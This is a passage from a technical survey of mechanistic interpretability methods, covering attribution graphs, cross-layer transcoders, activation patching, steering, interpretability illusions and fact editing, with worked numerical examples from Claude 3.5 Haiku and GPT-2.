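Researchers then group features that do the same job on the prompt into "supernodes". When the 18-layer model continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, matters here, so researchers group the three features into one supernode. Grouping depends on judgement, and none of the automatic methods that Ameisen and colleagues tried covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce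 the manual work. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before seeing the results of interventions, because groups chosen afterwards could easily be made to fit the results.

### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with "95". Its attribution graph has several parallel paths. On one, features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates features for sums ending in 5. On the others, features for the approximate size of each number lead to features for the approximate size of the sum, including one for sums near 92. The paths meet in features for sums ending in 95 and in the output, where they combine to give 95, the only number in the low-to-middle nineties that ends in 5.

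Ameisen and colleagues call the intermediate features, such as "6 + 9", lookup table features, and they give a simple argument for why something like them is needed. Before the threshold, a feature that receives the two numbers separately computes one term for the first number plus one for the second. Calling this total h,

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

If both values on the left exceed the threshold, at least one value on the right must too. A feature that fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 will therefore also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step.

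To test the graph, they set groups of features to the negative of their original values and let the model continue:

| Features suppressed | What happened |
|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | The answer became 98 |
| Second number ends in 9 | The answer became 91 |
| Approximate size of either number | The magnitude path weakened, and the last-digit path was unaffected |
| "6 + 9" | The answers spread over a range of about 5 |
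| Sum ends in 95 | The answers spread over a wider range |

Suppressing the 6 leaves the last-digit path with only a 9, and 9 + 9 ends in 8, so the answer 98 fits the account. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should leave 6 + 6 and give 92, but the model answered 91. The graph doesn't contain a "9 + 9" step, so 98 may be partly luck, and Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into these particular numbers. The better evidence is that both answers stayed in the nineties. Suppressing either digit disrupted the last-digit features but left the magnitude features mostly intact, as one would expect if the model computes the last digit and the magnitude separately.

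Addition features are also unusually easy to label, because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and plot which ones made each feature fire. Before they did, examples from ordinary text had misled them into labelling a "6 + 9" feature as "the sum ends in 5". Labels for vaguer concepts, which nobody can check as thoroughly, are probably wrong more often.

The plots also made it possible to look beyond a single sum. The part of a virtual weight that comes directly through the residual stream is the same on every prompt, so in principle it describes a general algorithm. Most of these connections made sense among features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. They are much harder to interpret across all features, because features that never fire together can still have large weights between them.

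### Why the graph is a hypothesis

All of these edges belong to the local replacement model. Olah (2025) uses "mechanistic faithfulness" for the question of whether a sparse replacement works the same way as the part it replaces, and draws a comparison with sorting algorithms, which reach the same result by different steps. If two signals always agree in the training text, a CLT can use one where the model uses the other and be just as accurate.

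The CLT's design also favours leaving out intermediate steps. Suppose the model's first layer detects A, its second layer uses A to detect B, and B raises the score of the answer. A CLT feature can write to later layers, so the feature for A can supply the second layer's output directly, without a feature for B. The sparsity penalty favours this solution because it needs only one active feature. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports this behaviour in a toy model of Boolean logic whose true circuit was known. The CLTs replaced circuits with several steps with sums of one-step circuits that still gave the right outputs.

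Something similar may happen in language models. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", paths from the tokens to the answer had an average length of 2.3 in the CLT graph and 3.7 in a graph made with a transcoder for each layer. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then kept reinforcing each other. The CLT graph showed none of this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does reinforce these features in this way, their CLT is unfaithful here. Graphs with shorter paths are easier to read, but the paths may be short because of the CLT rather than the model.

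### How well the perturbations matched

Only changes to the original model can show whether that model uses the mechanism in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how the activations of later features changed. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph. A feature's influence along all paths was also a better predictor of how its ablation affected the output than its direct edge or its activation.

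They then made the same perturbation in the original model and in the local replacement, with attention fixed in both, and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length pointing 37 degrees apart would give these figures. After several more layers, the changes matched much less closely, especially in size. The researchers suspect that the fixed rescaling is partly responsible. Larger CLTs reconstructed activations more accurately but were, if anything, slightly less faithful. An edge between nearby layers is therefore more trustworthy than a long chain of edges, and training a bigger CLT is unlikely to change that.

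The case studies are harder to score because some of the agreement in them is guaranteed. When the researchers change a feature, they compute the new MLP outputs once and hold them fixed over a chosen range of layers, since adding the feature's output again at each layer could count its effect twice. Within that range, the feature's direct effects on other features必 match the graph, so only the effects beyond the range test the graph. The researchers also tended to choose the range that gave the largest effect, and they often set features to negative values because setting them to zero changed too little. Changing a feature's strength from 3 to −3 is twice as large a change as removing the feature. These experiments are therefore much better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

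Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. Their best example is the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Claude 3.5 Haiku answers with "Austin". Its graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a shortcut that skips Texas. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Damaging the model would be unlikely to produce the capital of the substituted state, so this is good evidence for the intermediate step. They report that the method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

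### What the graphs leave out

#### Attention

Fixing the attention patterns keeps the edges linear, but it leaves out why a head attends to a particular token. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The original graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" without showing why the model attends to it. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but it doesn't show how the model determined that B was correct.

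Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap four months later. Like ACC++, their method splits a head's attention score into a sum, but it uses learned features instead of the outputs of components. If the features have strengths a_i and directions v_i at the receiving token, and strengths b_j and directions u_j at the source, then

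score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (v_iᵀ Ω u_j) + terms for biases and reconstruction errors

where Ω again combines the head's query and key weights. Each term in the sum measures how much one pair of features encourages or discourages attention. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge. There can be an enormous number of routes through several heads, so they use sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, which limits each edge to a single step of attention. The cost is that effects through the MLP layers are no longer linear.

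In the Sally example, the important heads attended to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features that these heads read at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunts' names. They had to scale down the features for roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, apparently because other heads compensated. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, they needed fewer than half as many.

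In the multiple-choice example, the heads attended to options that carried "correct answer" features. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to A or C changed the model's answer to A or C, respectively.

The method also led to a mechanism that its developers had not expected. When the model answered questions such as whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attended to "banana" if the stated colour was right, and another set did so if it was wrong. The model did not seem to recall the banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question. Changing "yellow" to "red" in the input to these heads was enough to turn a "yes" into a "no". The same heads appeared to check simple sums.

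Attention scores still explain only part of an attention pattern, because a token's share of a head's attention also depends on the other tokens' scores. A token can receive a large share because the others scored low, and researchers have to look for these cases by hand. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead splits the space in which queries and keys are compared into a few interpretable parts.

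#### Unexplained error

An error node has no inputs, so every path that reaches one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues use a replacement score to measure the share of influence on the answer that goes all the way back to the prompt's tokens. On one prompt, the CLT graph scored 0.61 and the graph from per-layer transcoders 0.37, although their completeness scores were similar, at 0.80 and 0.78. Losses compound along a path, so if a fifth of the influence is lost at each step back from the answer, 64% remains after two steps.

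Errors are most common on unusual text. When someone used a jumble of capitals and misspellings to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, it refused, but almost all the nodes on the jumbled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal. The attention method has the same weakness. In the World War II example, error nodes hid much of how the "correct answer" features arose.

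#### Inhibition

A graph includes only active features, so it can show one active feature weakening another but not a feature that was suppressed completely. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know that the "can't answer" features were suppressed. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and focusing on features active in at least one prompt of each pair. This works when the researcher already knows which contrast to try. The attention work revealed some inhibitory effects, but researchers still have no general way to find the relevant inactive features among tens of millions.

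### Replications and open tools

Anthropic did not release its models' CLTs, so other groups had to train their own. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used GPT-2 small and a task that Michael Hanna and colleagues had studied in 2023, completing "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Hanna's group had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire's CLT matched the original model on 59% of tokens and had some features of this kind, but the overall results were less clear. The most influential feature for one answer favoured years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, and another acted only when the starting year was 11. A third promoted even years after odd ones, which has no obvious use in the task. Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt, and pooling several prompts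 might have given a clearer result.

A joint project by Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, reproduced many of the original findings in small open models. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) generally did better than per-layer transcoders, even when both had the same number of parameters. Training the transcoders to preserve the model's final predictions did not solve the problem of error nodes. In GPT-2, this training reduced the divergence from the original output from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

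The tools have since become much easier to use. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a library that computes the graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters and runs the follow-up interventions. It is also available through the website Neuronpedia, where users had generated more than 7,000 graphs by the time of the joint project's report. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, made it practical to train a CLT outside a large company. Training one for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 17 hours on eight H100 processors. They report a replacement score of about 0.8, but their graphs still treat attention as fixed. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends attribution graphs to models that process images and text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) extends them to image generators.

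Later work from Anthropic and its fellowship programme has also strengthened doubts about faithfulness. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many features in 13 open per-layer transcoders were close copies of single neurons. In the last third of the layers, these copies made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for every transcoder they tested except one. They also tested whether a transcoder responds to small changes as the MLP layer does, by comparing the derivatives of the two in Gemma 3 4B. On a score where 1 means a perfect match in direction, the transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron copies alone scored about the same, and all its other features together scored about 0.05. When they trained a transcoder twice from different random starting points, most features that appeared both times were neuron copies.

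The other features may still be useful. The transcoders had features for particular two-word phrases, which single neurons almost never detected, though it is unclear whether the model itself uses such features. The derivatives also cover only very small changes. The evidence on CLTs is thinner, since Shabalin and Piotrowski examined only two. In both, the features that made the most use of connections to later layers were the least like neurons, so the two researchers suspected that these connections do not reflect the model's own computation.

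One possible remedy is Jacobian matching, which Olah explored in his note on faithfulness. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as a training penalty for differences between the transcoder's derivatives and the model's. The transcoder is then trained to match the model's response to small changes as well as its output. This would rule out some of the alternative mechanisms, but large changes, such as reversing a feature's sign, could still affect the transcoder and the model differently.

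Even the addition example has a competing description. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. According to the joint project's report, attribution graphs break this structure into separate lookup features, and a graph of one sum cannot directly show how a model adds numbers in general. The descriptions may be compatible, since a lookup feature could be one small piece of a periodic pattern. Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons with such periodic patterns, all in one MLP layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found close copies of these neurons in three open transcoders, and ablating the copies' contributions cut the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

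## Changing one part and measuring the effect

Attribution graphs, probes and rankings of components identify parts of a model that may contribute to a behaviour. To find out whether the model depends on one of these parts, researchers have to change its value and measure the effect. What they can conclude depends on the value they substitute and on whether it affects the output through a route the model normally uses.

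### The patching procedure

Heimersheim and Nanda break patching into a few steps. For one attention head and the sentence about Mary and John, they are:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the clean sentence, in which John gives the drink, and a corrupted one in which Mary does.
2. Choose the activation to patch, here the head's output at the last token.
3. Run the model on one prompt and save that activation.
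4. Run the model on the other prompt, overwrite the same activation with the saved value, and let the later layers run as usual.
5. Measure the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" and compare it with the values from the two undisturbed runs.
6. Repeat this for the other heads and for many pairs of prompts.

In noising, the researcher puts the part's corrupted value into the clean run to test whether the behaviour breaks without the part's clean value. In denoising, the researcher puts the clean value into the corrupted run to test whether this is enough to restore the behaviour.

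Noising and denoising can identify different components. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when both words are present. The corrupted prompts contain random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour. Denoising the neuron restores it, but denoising the head doesn't, because "Peace" is still missing. The neuron's clean value already includes the head's contribution, so a component that passes a denoising test may be only the last step of a mechanism. Noising can miss a component if another one compensates for its loss.

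An ordinary patch changes the input to every later component, while path patching changes the input to only one chosen later component. Head A may affect the output through a later head B, or it may write to the output directly while B reads from A and strengthens or weakens the result. Patching A and B one at a time can't distinguish these cases, but patching only the direct path from A to the output can, because it has an effect only in the second case. In the Nobel example, denoising the path from "Nobel" to the head and the path from "Peace" to the neuron restores the answer, so the two words affect the answer by separate routes.

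### Ablation and steering

Ablation doesn't require a matched pair of prompts. In zero ablation, the researcher replaces the activation with zeros. Suppose a head always adds between 4.9 and 5.1 along some direction, and only the variation carries information. Setting the value to zero removes the variation, but it also removes a constant of about 5 that later layers have adapted to, and losing that constant may cause most of the damage.

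Mean ablation uses the average, 5, and so removes only the variation. But an average can be a value that never occurs. For example, if an activation is 1 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest, its average is 0. Resampled ablation uses the value from another prompt, often chosen at random. The model does produce this value, but it may not fit with the other activations in the run. If the other prompt is the corrupted one, resampled ablation is the same as noising.

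Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching to zero or mean ablation because it is more selective. An activation in the prompt "The Colosseum is in" may represent the landmark, the sentence's language and the fact that a location comes next. Ablation may remove all three, whereas patching from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and patching from an Italian translation changes the language. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that score answers, recommends zero ablation only when there is no contrasting prompt.

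Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the activation:

h′ = h + αv

The steering direction v is often the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts. If steering works, the model's output responds to v. Successful steering is weak evidence that the model normally uses v to produce the behaviour, because the researcher can scale v up as much as necessary.

| Method | New value | Question |
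|---|---|---|
| Noising | Corrupted value, in a clean run | Does the behaviour need this part's clean value? |
| Denoising | Clean value, in a corrupted run | Is this part's clean value enough to restore the behaviour? |
| Path patching | Either of these, along one connection only | Does this part affect that one directly? |
| Zero ablation | Zero | What happens if this part adds nothing? |
| Mean ablation | Average over many prompts | Does the behaviour depend on how this part varies between prompts? |
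| Resampled ablation | Value from another prompt | Does this part need the value that belongs to this prompt? |
| Steering | Normal value plus a multiple of a direction | Can a push in this direction change the behaviour? |

### Defining the effect

Statisticians use causal mediation analysis to work out how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, apply its definitions to patching. Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the corrupted prompt and M the part under study. Y(a) is the output on the clean prompt, and Y(a, M(a′)) is the output when the model runs on the clean prompt but M has its corrupted value. Then:

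total effect: TE = Y(a) − Y(a′)  
natural indirect effect (noising): NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))  
pure indirect effect (denoising): PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, so the total effect is 4. Putting a head's corrupted value into the clean run (noising) lowers the logit difference to 1, so the natural indirect effect is 2, half the total. The other 2 is the effect of changing the rest of the model's input while the head keeps its corrupted value.

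Denoising is measured separately, by putting the head's clean value into the corrupted run. If this raises the logit difference from −1 to −0.5, the pure indirect effect is 0.5, an eighth of the total effect. The gap of 1.5 between the two indirect effects is the interaction, the part of the head's effect that depends on the state of the rest of the model. The choice between noising and denoising can therefore change which heads look important. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 medium, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15.

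Researchers define the "natural indirect effect" differently. In Judea Pearl's 2001 definition, the rest of the system stays in its baseline state, which here means the corrupted run. Tyler VanderWeele calls that quantity the "pure indirect effect" and uses "natural" when the rest of the system is in its treated state. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow VanderWeele because noising is now more common. Two papers can therefore report a "natural indirect effect" for the same head after doing different experiments, so it is safer to say which value went into which run.

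### Patches that act through a dormant pathway

Lin and Liu list "pathway exclusivity" among the assumptions behind activation patching: the patch must not switch on a parallel route that is normally inactive. This assumption is most doubtful when researchers patch a single direction within a component. They do this because a component may carry several features, and they want to change only one. For a direction v of length 1, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

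h_B′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can change the output exactly as intended even though the model does not use v. This can happen when v is the sum of a disconnected direction, which differs between the two prompts but which later parts of the model ignore, and a dormant direction, which would affect the output but has the same value on both prompts. Patching either direction alone does not change the output. Patching along their sum takes the difference between the prompts along the disconnected direction and writes part of it along the dormant one, which changes the output.

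Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)  
y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only h₃ carries x to the output. The output does not depend on h₁, and h₂ is zero for every input. Suppose the network is running on x = 1 and the researcher patches from x = 5 along (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction that does not change h₃. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has the same effect as replacing h₃, but it works through h₂, which the network never uses.

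Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. The S-inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8, pass the position of the repeated name through the residual stream to the name mover heads in later layers. Earlier work had found that the layer 8 MLP, which lies between them, contributed little. Distributed alignment search trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. They used it to find one direction among this MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream after the MLP, and tested both on sentences with new names, objects and templates. In the results below, a fall of 100% means the average logit difference reached zero, and a larger fall means it favoured the wrong name.

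| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the part the name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

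Patching the whole MLP layer slightly helped the model give the right answer, but patching one direction within it removed almost half of the logit difference. Removing the part of that direction that cannot influence the layer's output eliminated most of this effect. Such parts are easy to find because the layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 entries, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity cannot affect its output. The direction from the residual stream kept nearly all its effect in the same test.

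Another possible explanation is that the MLP layer contains two directions that both carry the signal but whose effects normally cancel, so patching only one of them upsets the balance. The same explanation is possible for the three-unit network. Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely because, by their argument, such a pair should exist in almost any MLP layer that lies between two parts of a model communicating through the residual stream. They also replaced the layer's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. A layer with random weights has learned nothing about names, so finding such a direction isn't good evidence that a layer has learned to carry the signal.

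### The reply from Wu and colleagues

Several of the researchers who developed distributed alignment search reject the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) regard these directions as facts about how information spreads across a network. They point out that a network can copy its input in two ways at once, just as x − x + x equals x, and that there is no single right way to divide up the hidden units. They add that normal activations usually vary partly along directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful direction may also have a disconnected part.

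Wu and colleagues illustrate this with h₃ in the three-unit network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the true carrier of x. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and the part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch from x = 5 into x = 1 using only that part, the output rises to just 1.8, 20% of the full change, so h₃ would count as an illusion by this test.

But the 20% figure depends on how the vector is scaled. Makelov and colleagues define the test as a patch along a direction of length 1. Stretching (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length brings the output to 5, the full change. But the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 then passes the test as well, because the single output depends on only one direction, and after stretching, the part of each vector that affects the output is the same. So the three-unit network is too small for this test to distinguish a faithful direction from an illusory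 one. GPT-2's MLP layer has 768 outputs, so this objection doesn't apply to it in the same way.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the experiments. They consider changing 4.2% of the answers a failure to find any relevant structure, since their own method had reached about 85% on a reasoning task in another model. They object to using the fall in logit difference as a measure because it can be large when the probabilities barely change. If the probabilities of the two names go from 0.505 and 0.495 to 0.5025 and 0.4975, the logit difference falls by 50% but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a fall of nearly 50% matters for a single component, because three such components together would change the answer. Their argument seems reasonable here, since the starting logit difference was about 3.5, which is not close to zero.

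Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues found directions in GPT-2 XL that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Each direction was trained on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues argue that many directions could meet such a weak requirement without representing anything general, and that researchers should train on many facts and test on others.

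Despite their dispute, neither group thinks GPT-2 represents the order of the names in this MLP layer. When Wu and colleagues repeated the Mary and John experiment, the direction in the residual stream changed the answer as intended 70% of the time, while the one in the MLP layer did so 4% of the time. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, through which every earlier component's contribution to that token must pass, and confirming the result with evidence other than the effect on the output.

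### Activations the model never produces

In the three-unit network, h₂ is always 0 on normal inputs, so patching it to 2 created a state the network never enters by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) study this problem in general in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They note that some of the experiments by Lindsey and colleagues multiplied feature values by as much as 15.

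Even copying real values can create an unnatural activation. Suppose a model's activations for one kind of input fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. One prompt gives (1, 0) and another (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that this can happen with any shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also find that steering along the difference between two averages, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and a version of distributed alignment search all move activations measurably away from their normal distribution.

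An unnatural activation is harmless if its unusual part has no effect on what follows. If v is in the null space of the next weight matrix W, adding v to the activation h doesn't change the next layer's output, because W(h + v) = Wh. A change is also harmless if later layers use only the sign of a value and the sign stays the same. Whether a change is harmless depends on the claim being tested. A researcher studying W as a whole can ignore v, but one studying the individual products inside the multiplication cannot, because those products change even though their sums don't.

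The misleading case is easiest to see in their small network, which sorts inputs into two classes. It has four input values, h₁ to h₄, and three hidden units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)  
u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)  
u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs A if u₁ + u₂ + u₃ is above zero. The A inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the B inputs are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Subtracting the average B input from the average A input gives the steering vector (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

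| Input | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input, steered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input, steered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering makes the network classify both B inputs as A, but the first input changes class only because u₃ fires, and u₃ never fires on a real input. A researcher who looked only at the answers might wrongly conclude that the vector reproduces the network's normal way of recognising A.

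Grant and colleagues then moved the steered activations to the nearest mixture of real A inputs, and the network no longer answered A. They take this to confirm that the steering had worked through an unnatural state. But the nearest mixture in both cases is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A inputs, and the network doesn't classify that average as A either. Their example also shows that mean ablation can be risky, because an average of normal activations may not behave like any of them.

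An intervention can also have an effect that appears only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, a third answer, C, depends on u₃ plus a context value. On real inputs, C wins only if the context value is above 1.25. Steering the first B input lowers this threshold to 0.75. The effect doesn't show when the context value is 0.5, but at 1.0 the same intervention makes the network answer C.

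Their proposed correction is an extra term in the training of the subspace that the researcher patches. For each patched activation ĥ, they average real activations that have the properties ĥ should have after the patch, and call the result h_CL. Training then also minimises

L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

which pulls ĥ towards the average in both length and direction. In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this term made the patched activations more natural without reducing the share of patches that had the intended effect. In a synthetic classification task, training on a modified version of the term alone cut the distance between patched and normal activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and patches succeeded more than 99% of the time either way. The resulting subspaces also worked better on classes left out of training.

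Grant and colleagues present this as a first step. The modified version has had only simple tests, and the method reduces both harmless and harmful deviations without distinguishing between them. A smaller deviation can still switch on a hidden unit. The term also pulls activations towards an average, and their own small network misclassifies that average.

### Finding a fact and editing it

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues reasoned that if an intervention shows where a model stores a fact, that should be a good place to change the fact. Causal tracing, their noise-based form of denoising, had pointed to the early and middle MLP layers, so they developed ROME, which edits a fact by making a small change to the output weights of one of those layers.

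Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this reasoning on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact and layer, they measured how much of the lost probability came back when they restored the clean activations of that layer and its neighbours:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_clean − p_noised)

For the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, p_clean was 0.923 and p_noised was 0.001. If restoring a layer had raised the probability to 0.5, its tracing effect would have been 0.54. They then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one at various layers, and scored each edit by the rise in the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

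Tracing did not predict which layer would be best for editing a fact. In GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Those percentages partly reflect ROME's high average score, which was above 96% at every layer tested except the last and so left little variation for tracing to predict. But the result also held for other editing methods and for other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where the layer explained less of the variation. Across all the combinations, the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2%. It helped most when the researchers made the editing task resemble tracing, by forcing the model to give the right answer to a noisy prompt.

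Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing address different questions. Tracing measures where the model carries information about the fact, while an edit can succeed elsewhere by overriding that information. Makelov and colleagues later gave a more specific explanation by showing that a ROME edit is close to an intervention on one direction among an MLP layer's neurons. The edit can therefore work by creating a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer stores the fact. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the edit and the intervention had very similar effects. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction in four of these layers, the editing score fell below 0.001.

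Later work gave further reason to doubt that edits show where a behaviour is located. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) developed a way to find the best possible edit at a given place in a model. In their example, the best edits at randomly chosen places could be as effective as retraining the whole model for the target behaviour. A successful edit at the proposed place is therefore weak evidence of location unless the researcher also tries equally optimised edits at other places.

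Locating a fact more precisely may still reduce side effects. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that editing methods that rely on causal tracing tend to disturb similar but unrelated facts. A method that selected individual neurons changed the target facts more reliably and disturbed other facts less often, but it made the model's text somewhat less fluent. Hase and colleagues compared layers, so their result doesn't rule out a benefit from selecting neurons.

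The benefit of targeting located parts may also depend on the type of task. Research on editing and on unlearning (training a model to lose some knowledge or skill) often finds that targeting these parts works far better than targeting random ones. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports evidence against this as a general rule. It argues that most of the successful cases involve factual knowledge, which depends mainly on MLP layers, and that the circuits for this knowledge tend to stay in place during further training. Skills that depend on attention heads can move to other components, so a circuit found before training may be out of date by the end of it.

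### Checks on an intervention

A common control is to repeat the intervention with random directions of the same length, but this test is easy to pass. In GPT-2 small's residual stream, the cosine similarity between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.04, so a random direction barely changes what later layers read, and almost any direction related to the task will have a larger effect. If the researcher found the direction by optimisation, a fairer control is to run the same optimisation where it should fail. Makelov and colleagues did this with random weights, and Wang and Veitch did it with random locations.

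The researcher should also measure behaviour that ought to stay the same. Hase and colleagues did this for edited facts with a neighbourhood score. After changing a fact about Paris, they checked how much the probability of the new answer had changed for a similar subject, such as Marseille:

score = 1 − |p_after − p_before| / (0.5 + |p_before − 0.5|)

A score of 1 means no change. If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the score is 1 − 0.3/0.9 = 0.67. An edit that does nothing also scores 1, so *Precise Localization of Memories* disregards this score when the edit has failed.

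A dose-response curve shows how the effect grows with the size of the intervention. In the two-class network of Grant and colleagues, let t be the fraction of the steering vector added. For the second B input, the score rises steadily as 0.25t, through the same unit that responds to a real A input. For the first B input, the score stays at zero until t reaches two thirds, then climbs quickly as the hidden unit switches on. A sudden rise like this is a reason to check which units have become active, but it doesn't prove that something is wrong, because normal computation has thresholds too. A smooth curve doesn't rule out a problem either, since the effect of the dormant pathway in the three-unit network grows linearly.

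Measuring the distance from normal activations would expose that pathway, because h₂ becomes 2 when every real input gives 0. For a larger model, Grant and colleagues compare patched activations with normal ones using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. Their baseline is the same distance between two samples of normal activations. They recommend reporting any deviation outside the null space and checking whether the intervention activates units that are inactive on natural inputs. They also recommend repeating the intervention in different contexts, because a hidden effect may not appear on the prompts the researcher first chose, although testing every context is not feasible.

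## Separating parts that replace or depend on one another

Changing one part at a time can mislead a researcher when another part can do the same job, or when the part works only with another. For example, two invented circuits each have two parts, A and B, which are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the corrupted one. The "either" circuit outputs 1 if at least one part is 1, and the "both" circuit outputs 1 only if both are.

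| A | B | Output of the "either" circuit | Output of the "both" circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

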